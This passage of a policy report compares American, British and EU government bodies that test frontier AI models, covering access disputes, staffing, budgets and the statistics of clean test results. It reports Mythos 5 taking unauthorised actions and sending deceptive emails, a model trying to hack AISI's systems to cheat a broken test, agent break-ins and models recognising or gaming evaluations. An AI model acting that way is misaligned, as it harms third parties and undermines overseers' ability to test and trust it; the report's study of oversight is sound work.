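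| Range of risks | Cyber, biological, chemical, loss of control, persuasion | Cyber first | Broad, but not national security | Cyber in the June order; wider at CAISI |

Britain's biggest advantage over the United States is openness. In September, AISI published an unflattering report on GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model. CAISI has never published such a report on an American company's newest model. OpenAI probably kept cooperating with AISI, which later tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. That would have been very hard without OpenAI's help. This is only one company and one report, but it weakens the argument that testers must avoid publishing criticism to keep their access.

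AISI's openness is limited, though. Britain's freedom of information law covers the science ministry but not GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, and it exempts material that GCHQ supplies. As AISI relies more on the NCSC, the public has a legal right to see less of AISI's work.

The AI Office has the strongest legal authority, but its independence is harder to judge. No American president can dismiss its staff or move them to the White House. However, the Commission, which would impose any fine on OpenAI, also negotiates trade with Washington, and President Trump has threatened tariffs over European digital rules. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) predicted that the new powers would worsen already tense relations with American developers. An official who found a dangerous fault in an American model would have to consider whether European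 carmakers could lose their export market if the office acted on it.

None of the three foreign bodies can stop a domestic developer from serving foreigners, which is the American government's strongest power. Good testers may be more useful to Britain and Germany than that power, which they couldn't use on most frontier developers anyway.

### Seventeen days without access

Critics object that the British model works only with the support of American companies and the American government. The American government stopped supporting it in September 2026.

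Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the United States had tested them. The request came from the office of the National Cyber Director. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and offered it only to American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the request also affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September.

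An administration official explained that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models, and that the developers were "American companies". The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, officials had applied it loosely, because AISI had helped to test Claude Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch in June.

The administration reversed the request, *The Telegraph* reported on 11 October, 17 days after the restriction became public. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes the change as a softer American stance on international safety work. Nobody has publicly explained the reversal. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer count on early access, and want it to do more work that doesn't depend on access, such as helping British testing companies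 and researching ways to verify what AI systems do.

A British law requiring access would help against a company that didn't want to cooperate, and it might be effective against Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London. It would have done much less in September, when the obstacle was the American government. If Washington backed such a request with export controls, an American company that obeyed a British order could be committing a crime at home. Most companies in that position would rather stop selling in Britain than obey the order.

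The EU has a larger market to bargain with but faces the same problem, because its powers depend on a developer offering a model in Europe, and a developer can choose not to. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. A thief could use a stolen model like Mythos 5.1, offered only to American organisations, to attack a European hospital even though the model was never on the European market.

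AISI does give Washington reasons to keep sharing, though they didn't prevent the September request. Several foreign institutes and testers, including some in the United States, use its free testing software, Inspect. AISI also gives American officials a second set of results from people who don't work for them. The two countries agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the end of that year.

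If the United States permanently cut Britain off, AISI could still test models whose weights anyone can download. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that the hacking abilities of two leading open models matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. British testers would therefore learn roughly what a closed American model could do about half a year after its release, when criminals could already download an open model with the same abilities.

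## Whether governments have the staff and tools to test frontier models

Britain's AISI regained early access to American models in October 2026. Such access is useful only to a body with enough skilled people and computing power to run hard tests. Even AISI, which has the largest known team, faces problems that more staff wouldn't solve. New models quickly become too capable for its tests, and they often detect signs that they are being tested.

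### What each body has to work with

In August 2026 Gold put CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and its annual funding at less than $15 million. ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members ask for more money, gives CAISI's allocation as $10 million of the $1.85 billion Congress gave NIST, or about 0.5 per cent. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Congress in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. But according to NIST, the administration's 2027 budget request would cut its laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and a House version would provide slightly less. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, will therefore probably have little extra money for it.

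AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The computing figure covers a national programme that AISI shares with other researchers, so it overstates what AISI's testers can normally use.

Counts of the EU's staff depend on who is included. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, published just before enforcement began in August, lists 36 people in the unit that evaluates frontier models. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 staff, most of them technical, out of more than 140 in the whole AI Office. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives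 a total of 71 by adding the unit that handles regulation and compliance.

Much less is known about the three agencies that President Trump put in charge in June. CISA has already lost about a third of its workforce and would lose about $707 million under the President's 2027 budget, according to GovExec's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). The NSA keeps its staffing and budget secret, including how much it spends on testing AI models. A leaked document put its 2013 budget at nearly $11 billion. The Treasury has not announced a testing team.

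| Body | Staff | Annual budget | Top pay | Computing power | Access to frontier models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | About 30 in all (August 2026) | $10 million (2026) | About $200,000, the ordinary federal ceiling | Rented servers and developers' cloud services | Voluntary agreements with five developers (May 2026) |
| AISI | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million | £145,000 (August 2026) | Priority use of a £1.5 billion public programme | Voluntary; interrupted in September 2026 |
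| EU AI Office | 36 in the unit that evaluates models (August 2026) | Part of the Commission's budget | EU staff scales | No public figure | Legal power to demand it since August 2026 |
| CISA | A third fewer than in early 2025; testers unknown | $707 million cut proposed for 2027 | About $255,000 under a special cyber scheme (2021) | No public figure | None to Mythos Preview in April 2026; joint lead since June |
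| NSA | Classified | Classified | No public figure for testers | Very large; details classified | Mythos Preview by April 2026; joint lead since June |
| Treasury | No known testers | None announced for testing | About $200,000 for most staff | None announced | Joint lead since June |

AI companies spend far more than CAISI's annual allocation of $10 million. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act for developers of models that cost at least $100 million to train, The Next Web reports. Training one model at that threshold costs ten times CAISI's allocation. A developer with $17 billion in quarterly revenue takes in $10 million in less than an hour and a half.

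The pay gap is also wide. Thomas's figure of about $1 million a year for a good AI engineer may be low for the best-known companies, since *The Wall Street Journal* reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

### Why testers are hard to hire

Salary limits matter less than these figures suggest. AISI's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement from summer 2026, says most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. At $1.30 to the pound, the top figure is about $190,000, which is slightly less than the American federal ceiling, yet AISI has at least three times as many staff as CAISI.

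AISI reaches even that level only by bypassing the civil service pay scale. At its top grade, the base salary is £74,605 and a "technical allowance" adds £70,395. The US government has also made exceptions. In 2021 the Homeland Security Department opened a separate personnel system for cybersecurity specialists, with salaries of up to about $255,000 and, in rare cases, about $330,000.

The British advertisement also offers early access to models, "ample compute" and the chance to publish. In June 2026, CAISI could offer the same access, but its staff had just learned they couldn't publish their reports. For a researcher who has already decided to give up most of a private salary, the chance to publish could easily be the deciding factor.

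Security clearance requirements further limit whom governments can hire. American clearances are generally open only to citizens, and many leading AI researchers in the United States are not citizens. AISI also requires clearance, but it can consider applicants of any nationality, though they normally need five years' residence in Britain.

Testers who have worked at an AI company are valuable, but they often own shares in it. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to work on a matter that affects their own finances. A former OpenAI engineer with shares would have to either sell them, which is harder when the company isn't listed on a stock exchange, or stay away from OpenAI's models. The law also applies once an employee starts negotiating for a job, so a tester discussing a job with Anthropic has to stop testing Claude. On a team of 30, each of these absences leaves noticeably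 fewer people to test the models.

Politics also makes government jobs less secure. CAISI lost two directors between April and July. "You have to be a missionary to do this job," a policy expert told Gold. The move of three senior officials to the White House would remove about a tenth of CAISI's staff from the Commerce Department. The Brennan Center found in June that CISA had lost nearly all its senior career officials and had gone without a Senate-confirmed head since the President took office. The NSA had avoided steep cuts, but its leadership had been through a political purge the year before.

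The European Commission is more stable but hires slowly. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had more than 125 staff and hoped to recruit another 35 by the end of that year. Virkkunen later put the figure at only "more than 140". The Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027 to the two units that supervise general-purpose models, which would give those units roughly 111 posts. Pour Demain, a think tank whose report Lawfare cites, thinks the office needs at least 160 people for that work by 2030.

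### How many models would be under review at once

The number of testers a government needs depends on how often developers release models. If they release N covered models a year and each review lasts 30 days, the average number under review at any time is

N × 30 / 365

The government hasn't published a count of covered frontier models, and the threshold is classified, so any value of N is an estimate. One estimate comes from counting the main models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched in the six months after the June order. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 (counted together with Fable 5), Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. That makes ten, or 20 a year. Some of them might fall below the threshold, but the count leaves out Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. If those four together released as many models as Anthropic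 and OpenAI, N would be 40.

| Covered models a year | Average under review | CAISI staff per review | AISI technical staff per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1.6 | 18 | 61 |
| 40 | 3.3 | 9 | 30 |

These numbers overstate the staff available per model because they assume everyone tests models full-time. CAISI's 30 people include managers and administrators, and the agency also evaluates Chinese models, writes guidance and builds new tests. If half of staff time goes to reviews, CAISI would have four or five people per model in the lower row to cover hacking, biology, chemistry, loss of control and safeguards. One person per subject can run existing tests but has little time to investigate a strange result.

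Launches also come in clusters. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all came out on 22 September, so 30-day reviews of all three would have started on the same day in August. Mythos 5.1 was out by 9 September, when *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic had bypassed the British testers for the first time. Its review would have overlapped with the other three. With four reviews at once, CAISI would have had seven or eight people for each, even if its staff did nothing else.

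AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* offers a rough check on these figures. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, or roughly 15 a year, though the institute was growing for much of that time. That is fewer than the 20 a year from Anthropic and OpenAI alone.

### How much a clean result can prove

Even a large team can't rule out rare failures in 30 days. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time it does a certain task, and each test is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is

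(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this equal to 5% and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Even at that rate, an agent that handles a million tasks a day would fail 100 times a day.

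Real evaluations are much smaller. In the British tests that went wrong in July, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 35%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Forty-three runs are plenty to catch such a frequent failure, but if the true rate had been 1%, the testers would have had about a 65% chance of seeing no failures.

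Running 30,000 tests is expensive when each test is a long task. The fastest run on AISI's Zero Energy network cost $50 and took 5 hours 18 minutes. At that rate, 30,000 runs would cost $1.5 million, and finishing them within 30 days would require running about 220 at once, day and night. Testing 20 models a year this way would cost $30 million, three times CAISI's allocation, and would cover only one kind of task.

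The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for models that cheat in its tests, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor caught 80% of failures, the testers would need 37,500 clean runs instead of 30,000.

The assumption that test runs are independent is harder to satisfy. Thirty thousand runs on one simulated network show how a model behaves there, but not how it would behave on a hospital's network, where unusual software might trigger a failure that the simulation never could. Testing many different situations a few times each is usually a better use of money, but it can't give a tight bound on the failure rate in any one of them.

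### Tests that wear out

A benchmark stops being useful once every leading model does well on it. AISI has two simulated networks, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy, that a leading model failed to complete and a newer one completed within months. GPT-6.2 Astra now completes Zero Energy every time, so testers need a harder network to tell whether the next model is better.

The specialists who run the current tests also have to build harder ones. If a lead agency put all its staff on 30-day reviews, it would meet its deadlines for a while, but its tests would then be too easy for new models.

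Results also depend on how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a July briefing from AISI, which advised readers to consider the computing budget behind any estimate of cyber risk. AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A criminal group that expects to steal $10 million might spend $5,000 on computing for a single attack. If the government stops a test after spending $50 and the model has not succeeded, that is weak evidence of what the group could do.

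Thresholds are hard to define because test results can depend on how many tokens a model is allowed to use. A model might fail a hacking test with 10 million tokens and pass it with 100 million, so it is unclear which models a threshold covers unless it specifies the token budget. The NSA's benchmark may well specify one, but the benchmark is classified, so developers can't know whether their results are comparable.

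Strong models can also spoil a test by looking for a way around it. AISI once set up a hacking evaluation incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. If the attempt had worked, the model might have found the answer without solving the problem, and a tester who looked only at the score would have misunderstood what happened.

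### Models that suspect a test

Capability tests measure what a model can do, while alignment tests measure how it behaves when it has a chance to misbehave. Alignment tests are less reliable if the model detects that it is being tested.

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported what AISI saw in its tests of unreleased models. They tracked the properties that help a monitor catch an AI agent doing something wrong, and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's accompanying findings, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, report that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

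Anthropic's own figure for the finished model is 43%, but it measures something narrower. The company used tools that read a model's internal activity, and counted a transcript only if the model's suspicion that it was being tested appeared to shape a real choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) compares this with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse. Without that information, a regulator can't correct for the effect.

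A model that thinks it is being tested might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or hide an ability that would get it restricted. It might also behave worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found signs of this last effect when they recreated AISI's July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often used invalid reasoning to conclude that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

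Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thought it was in a simulation. This is sensible, since in July the model was wrong about that and sent deceptive emails to real people. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute between AISI and Anthropic over whether this came from better training or from recognising the test.

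OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal the test. More realistic tests would help, but AISI learned in July that realism can be dangerous, after giving its agents the internet access that real attackers have. AISI needed the tighter controls it has since introduced, although blocking most of the internet can also help a model detect a test.

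Developers have not solved the problem of reliably testing frontier models either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

### Borrowed capacity and its price

Agencies can add skilled people most quickly by using outside evaluators. In October Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI, to help agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). CAISI gets a test it might not have had the staff to write. But Scale sells data and services to AI developers, and Meta bought nearly half of the company in 2025. CAISI should at least have its own chemists check the questions before using DualChem to judge a Meta model.

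Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller than the EU's own supervisory team. The Federation of American Scientists proposes federally funded research centres, which would add to that pool. The group concedes that an extra assessor takes time and resources but thinks the burden is manageable. However, losing even a week of a 30-day review to extra paperwork would be serious.

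Secondments bring in people for a year or two while their employers keep their jobs open. They work best with universities. American agencies can borrow academics under a 1970 law on staff exchanges, but that law doesn't cover employees of AI companies. The exclusion is probably sensible, because someone on loan from Google would be testing the products of the company they would return to, or those of its competitors. A government could still use company engineers to build testing software, where a conflict of interest does less harm than in judging a particular model.

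Automated testing saves the most labour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access in roughly 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute per flagged transcript, human reviewers would have needed about 85 working years, or nearly three years for all of CAISI's staff.

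Claude was checking Claude, which is a weakness because a model might share the blind spots of the model it reviews or be lenient towards it. A government can reduce this risk by using another developer's model or an open-weight one, and by planting known failures to see how many the reviewer catches. The government still needs people skilled enough to check a sample by hand and notice what the reviewing model missed.

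Anthropic's search also shows that preparing records for an outside evaluator can lead a company to find problems it had missed. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three break-ins but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company discovered the missing set in August while gathering files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in, from January.

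Company records are also useful because they cover ordinary work, when a model is less likely to behave as though it is being tested. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Records help most with monitoring and investigation, which a 30-day review before release barely covers.

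If the developer picks the records, the government sees what the developer wants it to see. A useful right of access would let officials choose the dates and search terms, with strict limits to protect customers' private conversations. The EU comes closest, since its AI Office can demand information about a model. But developers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025, according to WSGR Data Advisor, and officials can ask only about things they suspect. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that Europe learned of the Hugging Face breach "from a corporate blog".

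Institutes can also share the work. In mid-2026 AISI made a joint statement with Germany on AI safety, agreed to exchange research and advice on testing with Australia's institute, and released more of its testing software for anyone to use. If one country built the chemistry tests and another the hacking tests, each could build better ones. But a mistake in a shared test would mislead every government using it. The institutes would be wise to share software and methods but keep some of their tests separate, so that they can check each other's results independently. They would still depend on Washington for early access to American models.

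### What a new lead agency could and couldn't fix

Moving oversight to another body would change some of the staffing problems. The Energy Department's contractor-run laboratories could pay more, and so could an industry-funded watchdog. The Treasury's Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which is funded by fees from banks, has its own pay scale, but Congress would probably have to extend that arrangement before the Treasury could use it to hire AI testers.

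Giving the work to the NSA would solve the clearance problem for people who already work there but make it worse for new recruits, since the agency can't hire the many researchers who aren't citizens, and those it does hire can publish very little. The rules on shares and job offers would apply in any federal department. Any department would also be exposed to political turnover, because the President can replace its leaders.

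A different lead agency would have the same number of models to review and need the same 30,000 clean runs to rule out a rare failure. It could perhaps make its tests harder for models to recognise. The NSA could test a model on copies of real government networks, which would contain fewer clues that the model is in a simulation. An agency with a legal right to company records could study how models behave during real work. CAISI could do both if Congress and the NSA gave it access.

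Moving the work could also reduce the number of experts doing it, because they don't always move with it. If a third of CAISI's staff left during a transfer, the same share that CISA has lost since 2025, CAISI would have 12 people available for each review instead of 18 if it tested 20 models a year, and six instead of nine if it tested 40.
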